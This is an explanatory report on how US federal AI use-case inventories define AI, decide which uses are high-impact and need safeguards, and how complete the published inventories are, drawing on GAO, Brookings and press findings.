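# How definitions of AI and AI agents in government inventories shape what gets overseen

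## What is a government AI inventory, and how does a system get onto it?

A government AI inventory, sometimes called a register, is a usually public list of the artificial intelligence that a government body develops, buys or uses. US federal agencies have published such lists since June 2022, according to the Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to GovExec (2026). Some entries are mundane, but others are politically charged. For example, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* highlights two tools at the Administration for Children and Families that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs.

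The inventory is partly meant to show the public and other agencies where officials use AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls the US inventories a crucial tool for building public trust. When an agency fills in an entry, it also decides whether that use of AI must undergo testing, monitoring and independent review, and whether the people it affects can appeal, so a definition can determine whether anyone checks a system at all.

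A system can escape full oversight in several ways. It may fall outside the legal definition of AI. It may count as AI but have no entry of its own, because the agency only ticked a general category such as "summarizing reports". Or it may have a full entry with a public description but lack the label that triggers extra checks. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and each has a different remedy.

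Most AI laws regulate AI systems, meaning software, or machines containing software, that work wholly or partly by AI. The legal definition varies by jurisdiction. The US inventory instead counts AI use cases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, writes the inventory's instructions. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. One model may therefore appear on the list many times, and several models working together may appear once. Use cases are harder to count when an agency gives every employee a chatbot and the employees find their own uses for it. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance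 on AI reporting* raised this problem when the 2025 rules came out.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software or devices. For example, a chatbot suggests flights to a traveler, while an agent can buy the ticket. No definition of an agent is generally accepted.

### How the US inventory came about

President Trump created the inventory through the White House's *Executive Order 13960*, dated December 3, 2020. Congress then made it a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, enacted on December 23, 2022. The U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* directs OMB to require an inventory from every agency head, but only "for a period of 5 years". OMB had 60 days from enactment to start, so unless Congress renews the requirement, it expires in December 2027 or February 2028, depending on whether the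 five years run from enactment or from the end of those 60 days.

At first, being listed in the inventory had few consequences. That changed in March 2024, when OMB under President Biden issued memorandum M-24-10. The memo created two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and required agencies to have safeguards in place for any AI in either category by December 1, 2024 or stop using it. The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) shows that agencies reported just over 1,700 use cases and placed 227 of them in the two categories. It also shows that, before the deadline, OMB granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of those 227.

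OMB replaced the policy before the extensions ran out. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 and, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, called for a revision of the OMB memos. On April 3, 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and gave agencies 365 days to apply a set of minimum practices to it.

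OMB circulated reporting instructions within the government on June 27, 2025. It did not publish them, but FedScoop obtained a copy. The first version set deadlines in November and December. The government then shut down for 43 days, and OMB moved the deadlines to December 22, 2025 for submissions to OMB and January 28, 2026 for public posting.

The statute creates the duty to keep a list, M-25-21 supplies the definitions and the checks, and the yearly guidance determines what goes on the form. An official with a new piece of software has to apply all three, which in practice means answering six screening questions. Is it AI? Does the duty cover this agency? Does an exclusion apply? Does the use need its own entry? Is it high-impact? May the agency keep it from the public?

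### Is it AI?

For the inventory, AI means what section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 says it means. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) reproduces the section, which has five limbs:

1. A system that carries out tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that can learn from experience and do better as it sees more data.
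2. A system, whether in software, hardware or some other form, for tasks that call for "human-like perception" or a similarly human-like ability to think, plan, learn, communicate or act physically.
3. A system "designed to think or act like a human", with cognitive architectures and neural networks as the named examples.
4. A set of techniques, machine learning among them, that aims to approximate a cognitive task.
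5. A system "designed to act rationally", including an "intelligent software agent or embodied robot" that reaches goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

A system counts as AI if it fits any one part of the definition. The parts overlap a good deal and, read literally, are very broad. For example, a hand-written chess program arguably qualifies because it solves a task that requires human-like planning. Federal law also contains a different definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. It is closer to the wording used abroad, but it does not govern the inventory.

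Vought narrows section 238(g) with four points of "technical context". The first confirms that the definition covers all varieties of machine learning, along with reinforcement learning and generative AI. Under the third, agencies may not exclude any system as too simple, whether because it has few parameters or because it was trained on little data. Under the fourth, a system can qualify whatever its degree of autonomy and whether or not a human oversees it.

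The remaining point of the definition excludes robotic process automation and anything else whose behavior is "defined only by human-defined rules", along with systems that learn solely by copying an observed practice exactly. Robotic process automation is software that follows a fixed script to perform clerical steps, such as opening a form, copying a number and pressing submit. A script that calls a trained model to read handwriting no longer runs only on human-defined rules, so the natural reading is that the definition covers it, even if the vendor sells it as robotic process automation. The memo adds that its requirements apply to the functionality that implements or relies on AI, not to the whole information system around it.

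Under the US definition, a regression with five weights estimated from old cases counts as AI, but a points table with five weights that a committee chose does not, even though the two may produce nearly the same decisions about the same people. Some other jurisdictions avoid this inconsistency by looking at how a system affects a decision, whatever its technology. In the US, if a system does not count as AI, the agency does not have to list it and none of the memo's checks apply, however much depends on the output.

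The four points appear in the same words in the previous administration's 2024 guidance, so the definition of AI does not explain any change in the number of entries or high-impact labels between 2024 and 2025.

### Is the agency covered, and does an exclusion apply?

The inventory requirement covers much of the executive branch. Vought uses a statutory definition of "agency" that includes departments, government corporations and independent regulators, which Executive Order 13960 had left out. One result is the *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public page where the Federal Reserve Board posts its lists. The definition excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including laboratories that do national defense research. An agency that uses no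 AI must say so in an email to OMB and in a notice on its website.

The large gap in the inventories is defense and intelligence, since the Department of Defense and the intelligence community do not submit one. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for high-impact AI, though the memo encourages them to follow those practices. Outside national security systems, the Department of Defense must follow the same minimum practices as a civilian department and publish summaries of any waivers. But outsiders cannot compare those summaries with an entry for each use, because the department publishes no such entries. In 2024 the department had to report aggregate figures on its AI, but the 2025 guidance does not include that requirement.

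OMB excludes two kinds of AI use from a covered agency's inventory. The first is AI that forms part of a national security system, which broadly means a system for intelligence, cryptography, military command or weapons, or one that handles classified information. Civilian departments also have such systems. The second is AI used to carry out basic or applied research. The agency must still report a research use if the research aims to develop a particular AI application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision or outcome about individuals, or if the agency has approved an agreement to move the AI into operations.

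The number of systems an agency lists can depend heavily on how it reads those exceptions. NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to report research and development work it previously left off, and that its use of AI had not greatly changed.

If neither exclusion applies, the use belongs in the inventory at any stage. OMB recognizes four stages: pre-deployment (development and purchasing), pilot, deployed, and retired. A discontinued use must be listed as retired for one more year before it is removed. These rules apply whether the agency built or bought the AI, and whether the AI stands alone or is part of another product. Officials who are unsure whether to report something should "err on the side of inclusion".

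### Does the use need its own entry?

Consolidated reporting is the newest of the steps. It lets an agency certify that it uses AI for certain common purposes without describing each instance. OMB's reasoning is that separate entries for every off-the-shelf product would be impracticable, but that the statute does not allow agencies to leave such uses out altogether. The OMB guidance lists 20 purposes:

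- Office routine: scheduling internal meetings, tracking time, transcribing or summarizing virtual meetings, sorting email, managing help-desk tickets, and cataloging the contents of a storage room from images.
- Writing and media: producing first drafts, improving prose, summarizing long reports, charting data, using the AI features of word processors, editing images and video, scheduling and managing social media posts, and curating news.
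- Technical work: generating code, searching agency information, managing or implementing security controls, and unlocking phones by face recognition.
- Travel: planning routes, and finding and booking accommodation.

The public learns much more about an AI use that is reported individually than about one that is consolidated. An individual entry can have up to 23 general fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor, the data behind it, and whether it involves personal information that the agency holds. A consolidated use appears only as a line on a list. If the same use occurs in many offices, the agency can report it once.

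Each recent round of inventory rules has treated commercial software differently. According to govCDOIQ's *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases per EO 13960*, the January 2023 instructions excluded common commercial products from the inventory. The 2024 guidance had no such exclusion and added a question on whether a use relied solely on off-the-shelf or free products. The 2025 rules fell between these two approaches. The Advancing American AI Act's definition of an "AI system" also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, giving word processors and map navigation as examples. Both still appear among the 20 consolidated purposes, which is possible because the inventory counts use cases rather than systems.

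The shortcut has one firm limit, which is that an agency must report a high-impact use individually even when it matches one of the 20 descriptions. Code generation for a payroll dashboard could go on the consolidated list, but so could code generation for an air traffic system if nobody at the agency considers its impact. The safeguard works only if the official determines whether a use is high-impact before ticking the box, and the form for consolidated uses gives little reason to do so.

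### Is it high-impact?

High-impact AI is AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something the memo protects. The first phrase is the principal-basis test. Vought protects six groups of things:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, for individuals or for entities;
- access to programs and opportunities such as education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs;
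- access to critical government services or resources;
- people's health and safety;
- public safety and critical infrastructure;
- strategic assets, including valuable property and information that the government has marked sensitive or classified.

A use is high-impact only if the stakes are high and the AI's output contributes enough to the decision. Having a human reviewer does not by itself take a use out of the category, since the memo allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight". But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process about, say, benefits or policing and still not be high-impact, because its output is not a principal basis for what the agency does.

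The memo lists 15 purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. They include safety-critical functions of infrastructure, robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, medical diagnosis and treatment, many law enforcement uses from face matching to crime forecasting, immigration risk assessments, benefits eligibility, benefit fraud detection, and federal hiring and firing. The presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of those areas, so agencies must apply the same test to listed uses as to unlisted ones. Pre-employment screening is on the list, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

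An agency rebuts the presumption internally, by having an official give written documentation to its chief AI officer, the senior official whom the memo makes responsible for AI governance. The agency publishes a summary of the determination and gives OMB the full version on request. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision process at all. She has a stake in the older wording, but the distinction is hard to apply because the memo gives no threshold or worked example for "principal".

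A "yes" has serious consequences. The agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, under conditions that reflect the real world. If the vendor will not share code or data, the agency can query the service and observe the results.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers purpose, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and cost. A reviewer who took no part in development must examine it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
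3. Monitor the AI after deployment for failures and adverse effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI, with two exceptions. First, a chief AI officer may waive a practice in writing on the ground that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Second, pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable.

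OMB's inventory form has nine risk-management fields, covering pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation. Agencies must complete them only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed, so they can leave all nine blank for a high-impact pilot that already affects real applicants. Most of the fields are multiple choice, so a reader can see that an agency reported testing a system, but seldom what the test found.

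The 2024 form asked whether the AI could carry out a decision or action "without direct human involvement" in a way that might significantly affect rights or safety, which would be useful for studying agents. FedScoop noted that this question was removed in 2025, along with the questions on notice to the public, opting out, and disparities between demographic groups.

### May the agency withhold it?

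An agency may omit from the public inventory an AI use that it reports to OMB if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the statute that lets people request federal records. OMB does not let agencies withhold a use just because the public never interacts with the tool, and it bars them from using the exception to hide waste, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

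Withholding a use only hides it from the public. The agency must still report it to OMB, and a high-impact use still needs testing and an appeal process. If the agency waives any required practice for a withheld use, it must publish how many withheld uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

Outsiders have little means of checking whether agencies follow these limits. In the early years of the inventory, John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told FedScoop that agencies interpret the exemptions themselves and that the public "can't easily test those withholdings like they can under the FOIA", where a refused requester can go to court. OMB also gets somewhat less information from the 2025 form. The 2024 question on withholding ended with "If yes, why?", which required agencies to justify their answer, but the 2025 version drops that follow-up.

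### A fraud-scoring model, from start to finish

Suppose a civilian benefits agency buys a model that gives each new claim a fraud score between 0 and 100. The vendor trained it on several years of past claims, some of which investigators had found fraudulent.

The model learned from data, so it meets the first part of the AI definition in section 238(g), and probably the fourth, even if it is a small statistical model. If the agency's investigators had written the scoring rules by hand (ten points for a shared bank account, twenty for an address already on file), the system would not be AI, and the agency would have no further obligations under the memo.

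The benefits agency is civilian, so the inventory duty applies. If the Department of Defense ran the same model on claims for military health benefits, it would not have to list the model, but the high-impact practices could still apply. The benefits agency's claims system is also not a national security system. A research exclusion might have covered the work early on, for instance while analysts studied fraud patterns in old records with no plan to build a tool. The exclusion ends once the purpose is to develop a tool for the agency or once the scores influence what happens to a claimant.

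None of the 20 consolidated purposes describes fraud scoring, so the model gets its own entry, whether or not it is off-the-shelf. Summarizing a lengthy report, however, is on the list. If a caseworker has a chatbot summarize a claimant's 80-page file, the public record will contain only the agency's certification that it uses AI for summaries, unless someone decides that the summary is a principal basis for the ruling on the claim.

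Detecting fraudulent use of government services is among the purposes presumed to be high-impact, but whether this model counts as high-impact depends on how the agency uses its score. If a score above 90 automatically suspends payment, the output is plainly a principal basis for an action with a material effect, and all seven practices apply. The nine risk fields also apply once the agency has fully deployed the model. If the score only sets the order of the investigators' queue, and an investigator reads every file before acting, the agency can document that the score is not a principal basis. The model then keeps its public entry but is exempt from the mandatory checks. A claimant near the top of the queue might object that the score was the main reason anyone opened the file, and that an investigation is itself a significant event. The memo's text supports either reading, and someone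 at the agency chooses between them.

When it publishes its inventory, the agency can reasonably withhold the signals that raise a score, since fraudsters would study them, but not the model's existence, its purpose or, if the scoring is high-impact and deployed, the agency's answer on whether claimants can appeal.

### The 2026 inventory

As of early December 2026, OMB appears to have published no instructions for the 2026 inventory, so the 2025 guidance is the latest public version. Agencies may already have new instructions, since the 2025 ones also circulated privately. M-25-21 still requires an inventory at least once a year.

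On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* is the same kind of list under the new name, and its page still describes a duty to report current and planned uses that are neither classified nor sensitive.

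The order could still change which systems count as AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at November 28. An executive order cannot amend section 238(g), an act of Congress. But OMB decides how agencies interpret that section, and it has already used that power to exclude rule-based software. If OMB uses the new definition in its next instructions, the first screening step will change for every agency at once, and inventory entries could be added or removed even if agencies' software stays the same.

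## How complete are the US federal inventories?

A federal inventory can fall short in four ways. An agency may publish no list. It may publish one that omits some of its AI. It may list a use but leave blank the fields on what the AI does and how the agency checks it. Or it may list software that is not AI, which inflates the total. Headline figures on completeness often don't distinguish between these problems.

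Nobody knows what share of federal AI the inventories capture, because there is no independent count. The people who know that an office uses a particular tool are usually the ones who fill in the form. Auditors therefore rely on partial checks, which can reveal gaps but cannot show that a list is complete. They compare a list with OMB's instructions, compare an agency's public list with its internal one, read agency documents and interview officials, or look for uses that outsiders have already documented.

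The main outside list dates from February 2020. Researchers at Stanford and New York University documented 157 AI uses at 64 agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work (Coglianese and Fu, 2023). They intended the list as a snapshot, so it is a minimum, and it predates the spread of chatbots.

Auditors also have access to different versions of the inventories. For a review of generative AI, GAO used the inventories that 11 agencies had submitted to OMB, while outside researchers have only the public version. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that OMB compiles its government-wide file from the lists agencies have already posted, so that file also omits any use an agency withholds from its own website.

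### Agencies that publish no list

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, reported on a search they made in October and November 2022, more than seven months after agencies were supposed to post their first inventories. The three Stanford researchers started from a federal directory of 278 agencies and removed the ones that Executive Order 13960 exempted, which left 220. For each agency they tried the web address that the order prescribed, a general web search, a search of the agency's own site and the library at AI.gov. Because the order did not explain whether a bureau should file separately from its parent department, they counted in several ways:

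| Agencies examined | Number | No inventory found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, with bureaus counted separately | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| Parent agencies only | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| All agencies with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Parent agencies with more than 400 employees | 37 | 21 | 57% |

Many of these agencies may have had no AI to list, and the rules at the time did not require them to say so. The researchers therefore also checked agencies where the 2020 report had documented AI. Under every way of counting, at least 47% of agencies lacked an inventory. The Department of Housing and Urban Development posted an inventory stating that it used no AI, although the 2020 report had found some there.

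Since then OMB has required agencies without AI to post a notice, but an agency can still go years without publishing an inventory. In May 2026 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had published its first inventory only that March. The public had no SBA inventory for 2021 to 2024, although the agency had AI at various stages of adoption before 2025. SBA officials could not determine why those inventories were missing, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover. GAO recommended written procedures that make particular people responsible for the inventory. SBA agreed, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

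Some of SBA's earlier uses may never appear on any list. SBA paused all its AI in March 2025, and in April 2026 only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects were exempt from the pause. The "retired" category in the OMB guidance covers only uses that an agency reported the year before, so it excludes any tool that SBA abandoned before it started reporting.

Late filing also explains why published accounts disagree about how fast the inventory grew. On December 17, 2024, the day after the submission deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By January 23, 2025, it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The whole increase of 376 came from four late filers: the Departments of Justice (240), Transportation (66) and Education (54), and the National Credit Union Administration (16). Justice alone accounts for the rise in rights-impacting and safety-impacting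 uses from 227 to 351.

The 2025 total of 3,611 is 105% higher than the December figure and 69% higher than the January one. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the larger increase. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the January figure of 2,133 as the 2024 total but also reports that the number more than doubled, which is true only relative to the December figure. The 69% figure is better because the December count left out agencies that had not yet filed. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), the source of the figure of 206 compliance extensions, has the same problem. Its data stop at December 16, 2024, so they exclude all 124 uses that Justice labeled as affecting rights or safety.

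Accounts of the 2025 inventory also disagree on the number of agencies. OMB counts 56, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found individual entries from only 41. The other 15 probably filed only the list of common commercial uses. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), shows what such a filing looks like. The commission, a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes, answered yes or no for each purpose on OMB's list and named the product behind each yes. For example, it listed Microsoft 365 apps, with 1 to 100 users, for editing images and other public affairs materials.

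The 2024 file also had 41 agencies. According to Brookings, nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine from the 2024 file have no individual entries in the 2025 file. These agencies may have closed, stopped using AI, moved all their uses to the consolidated list or failed to file, and the totals do not show which.

### Uses that agencies leave out

The most detailed evidence of AI uses missing from the inventories comes from one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Between April 2024 and March 2026, GAO compared the IRS's internal and public inventories, checked whether required fields were complete and dates consistent, and searched documents for AI that officials had not listed. When GAO found a tool that might have been omitted, it interviewed the officials responsible for it.

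In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI uses on its internal list. It had marked 65 as too sensitive to publish or as research exempt from public reporting, which left at most 61 (48%) for the public list. The share was similar in December 2024, when the IRS published 49 of 107. Agencies may keep both kinds of use off the public list, so these figures do not show that the IRS broke any rule. They are also a poor guide to other agencies, because few have as much fraud detection and criminal investigation to protect.

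GAO also found AI that was missing from the internal list. IRS officials said the agency had contracted for several AI-enabled tools to help build criminal cases, but none of them was in the inventory. Such an omission is more serious than withholding, because OMB cannot ask about a use that an agency never reported.

Other uses reached the list late. The IRS first published an inventory in August 2022, with 10 entries. GAO found 43 uses that the agency had started before then but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The 2022 list therefore included fewer than one in five of the uses that the IRS now dates to that period, although some of the 43 may have been exempt from publication. Another 27 uses went onto the list several months after they began, and 11 took a year or more. One was a tool that looks for possible insider threats among people who use IRS systems. Work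 on it began in November 2022, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

IRS officials blamed changing requirements and the time it took to explain them across the agency. Staff cuts are likely to make such delays worse. The team that maintains the inventory told GAO it had lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included checking the quality of entries and telling staff more clearly what they must report.

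Outsiders can sometimes find an omission by noticing AI in public. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* gives an example from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department's RealFood.gov website encourages visitors to ask an AI health questions and links to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. HHS did not list that use, though its consolidated list did include "xAI gov" as a product for writing first drafts and managing social media posts. The inventory therefore shows that HHS staff use xAI's software for office work, but not that the department sends the public to it for health advice.

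The largest known omission is the AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk led in 2025. Brookings found that the inventories do not account for this AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE*, Trump administration officials told some federal employees that DOGE was using AI to monitor at least one agency's communications for hostility to the president's agenda. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed public records requests to find out more.

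Without the records, outsiders cannot tell whether leaving out these tools broke the rules. OMB requires agencies to list AI regardless of who built or bought it, so a tool that DOGE staff ran on an agency's data seems to belong on that agency's list. But the agency might have withheld the use from the public, treated it as part of a national security system, or stopped using the tool before the next reporting date. It might also have left DOGE to report the tool.

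Agencies can also lawfully withhold information, which causes a similar difficulty. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's file in August 2026, has 24 entries whose details agencies declined to give, 15 of them from NASA. These entries still show that a use exists, but if an agency removes a use from its public list, it can't be counted from the file. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department has acknowledged that its 2025 inventory is incomplete because information-sharing restrictions apply to some of the material.

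### Fields left blank

In December 2023 GAO published its first broad audit of the inventories, covering 23 large civilian agencies but not the Defense Department. The auditors compared each agency's fiscal year 2022 inventory with what the instructions required. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. The other three agencies reported none.

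GAO found that five of the 20 agencies gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out the stage of development, for example, or did not indicate whether the agency could release the entry to the public. The Stanford researchers found no list at most agencies, but the two results are consistent because the studies covered different groups. GAO checked the quality of lists from the largest departments, most of which had filed one, while the Stanford researchers also covered many small agencies.

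GAO told each of the 15 agencies to fill the gaps and bring its data into line with the instructions. It lists all 15 recommendations as open, but its latest notes on them date from August 2024, before agencies filed their 2024 inventories, so "open" may only mean that GAO has not rechecked. In those notes, GAO reported that the 2023 inventories of the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs still lacked required information, and that the Transportation Department had compiled its new list using an earlier year's instructions.

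The 2025 inventory has blanks even in basic fields, and one of them affects the most quoted number about federal AI in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the official count of uses that agencies have "deployed or piloted" as 1,818. In the AI Analytics version of the file, agencies marked 1,040 uses as deployed and 440 as pilots, a total of 1,480. They marked another 1,479 as pre-deployment and 314 as retired. The remaining 338 entries have none of these four labels, and 338 is also the difference between 1,480 and 1,818.

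The likely explanation is that OMB counted every entry not marked as pre-deployment or retired. A Brookings calculation supports this. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with deployment information were in the pilot or pre-deployment stage, which matches 1,919 of the 3,273 labeled entries (59%) but not 1,919 of all 3,611 (53%). It is safer to say that agencies reported 1,480 uses as deployed or in pilots, and that up to 338 unlabeled uses may be as well.

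When an entry omits a use's stage, its safeguards are also harder to check, because agencies must complete the risk-management fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. This rule helps explain why two published figures for missing safeguard information differ. AI Analytics found that for each of eight safeguards, including testing, independent review and appeals, agencies had given no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. But those 445 include pilots and uses still in development, so 71% is not a rate of noncompliance. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, the right group for measuring compliance, and found that more than 85% of them lacked some of the required information.

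The Brookings figure is higher because its test is stricter. Brookings counted a use as lacking information if any required item was missing, and it counted safeguards described as "in process" as missing. The 85% figure shows that, for most deployed high-impact uses, agencies had not confirmed that every safeguard was in place. They may still have filled in part of the section for some of those uses.

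The answers that agencies did give are also informative. AI Analytics sorted them into common categories:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

For every safeguard in the table, more agency answers fell under "in progress" than under "in place". Some of these answers were probably out of date by the time OMB published the file in mid-April 2026, since agencies had been posting their lists since January and had until April 3 to finish the work. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that deadline, adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label. An agency that left an answer blank may also still have run the test. But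 paperwork does not explain all of the delays. When agencies asked in 2024 for more time to comply with the earlier rules, independent evaluations and impact assessments were among the practices they cited most often.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, so how much it discloses affects the government-wide figures more than anything HHS or NASA does.

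Inventory entries can also lack useful detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". GAO found that more than a quarter of IRS entries had no information on how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency. According to Brookings, most of the government-wide entries for 2025 do not indicate whether a contractor or the agency's own staff developed the system. Without that information, it is hard to know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

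Missing identifiers make it hard to track a system from one year to the next. Each use is supposed to have a code that stays the same even if the agency renames the tool. Brookings found no such codes in the 2025 lists of agencies including HHS, the State Department, the Department of Education and the General Services Administration. At the Treasury, offices followed different naming conventions. But OMB's guidance allows agencies to delete the identifier column from the version they publish. OMB's consolidated files for 2023 and 2024 also left the codes out.

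Researchers therefore have to match entries by name. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, or roughly half of the 2024 total. Agencies may have ended the rest, renamed them or dropped them from the list without explanation. If an agency stopped listing a controversial tool, or renamed it and moved it to a category with fewer requirements, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

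The inventories are also incomplete on privacy assessments. Federal law requires agencies to assess technologies that collect information about identifiable people and to make the assessments public. The inventory form has a field for a link to the assessment. FedScoop found that HHS indicated where the assessment was for only one of its 447 listed uses. For the others, HHS gave no link, described the assessment as forthcoming, or said it was not public. Some agencies dropped the field.

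Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, told FedScoop that an assessment the public cannot see "defies the entire point" of having one. But the number of missing links overstates the number of missing assessments, because many uses involve no personal information and one assessment can cover several systems, sometimes under a different name. On its form, OMB also asks for the link only "if publicly available", so an agency can leave the field blank without explaining why the public cannot see the document.

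### Entries that are not AI

Inventories can also wrongly include systems that are not AI, which makes them look more complete than they are. In its 2023 audit, GAO found two inventories with entries that the agencies later decided were not AI. In February 2024, GAO reported that Homeland Security's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, one of which department officials said was not AI.

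FedScoop's *DHS's initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn't AI* identifies the mistaken entry as Automated Scoring and Feedback, a predictive model for sharing information about cyber threats. The finding matters mainly because it revealed that the department's process for reviewing entries did not include checking whether the software was AI. One error in a sample of two is not enough to estimate the error rate across all 21 entries in the inventory.

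Homeland Security has since fixed that process, at least on paper. In October 2024 it issued guidance that makes an inventory manager in each part of the department responsible for accuracy. The manager must consult people with technical knowledge of each use, and a department-wide lead then reviews the submissions. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

Officials can also disagree in good faith about what counts. The IRS deleted some entries after deciding that it had mislabeled them as AI. Its officials told GAO that government-wide guidance required agencies to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024. But in its 2024 guidance, OMB told agencies not to exclude a system for being too simple. If agencies read the rules as the IRS did, they may have dropped statistical models from their lists even though the definition still covered them.

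Duplicates inflate the total further. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the 2024 figure of over 2,100 was probably too high because agencies confused AI systems with use cases. It noted that the Energy Department had listed one AI-assisted word processor several times. Employees told Brookings that some agencies had listed the general-purpose statistical software R and Stata as separate AI uses, while others left them out.

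Double listing can also show that offices judge the same tool differently. Two Justice Department offices each listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one marked it high-impact. Prison officials have used PATTERN to help decide who is eligible for early release, yet Brookings found no further details in the inventory about how the department manages the risks.

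OMB tells officials to include a use when they are unsure, in effect accepting some wrong entries to get fewer omissions. That is a reasonable choice for oversight, because readers can ignore an irrelevant entry but have no way to ask about a use that isn't listed. However, it makes the headline total a poor measure of how much AI the government uses.

### Has reporting improved?

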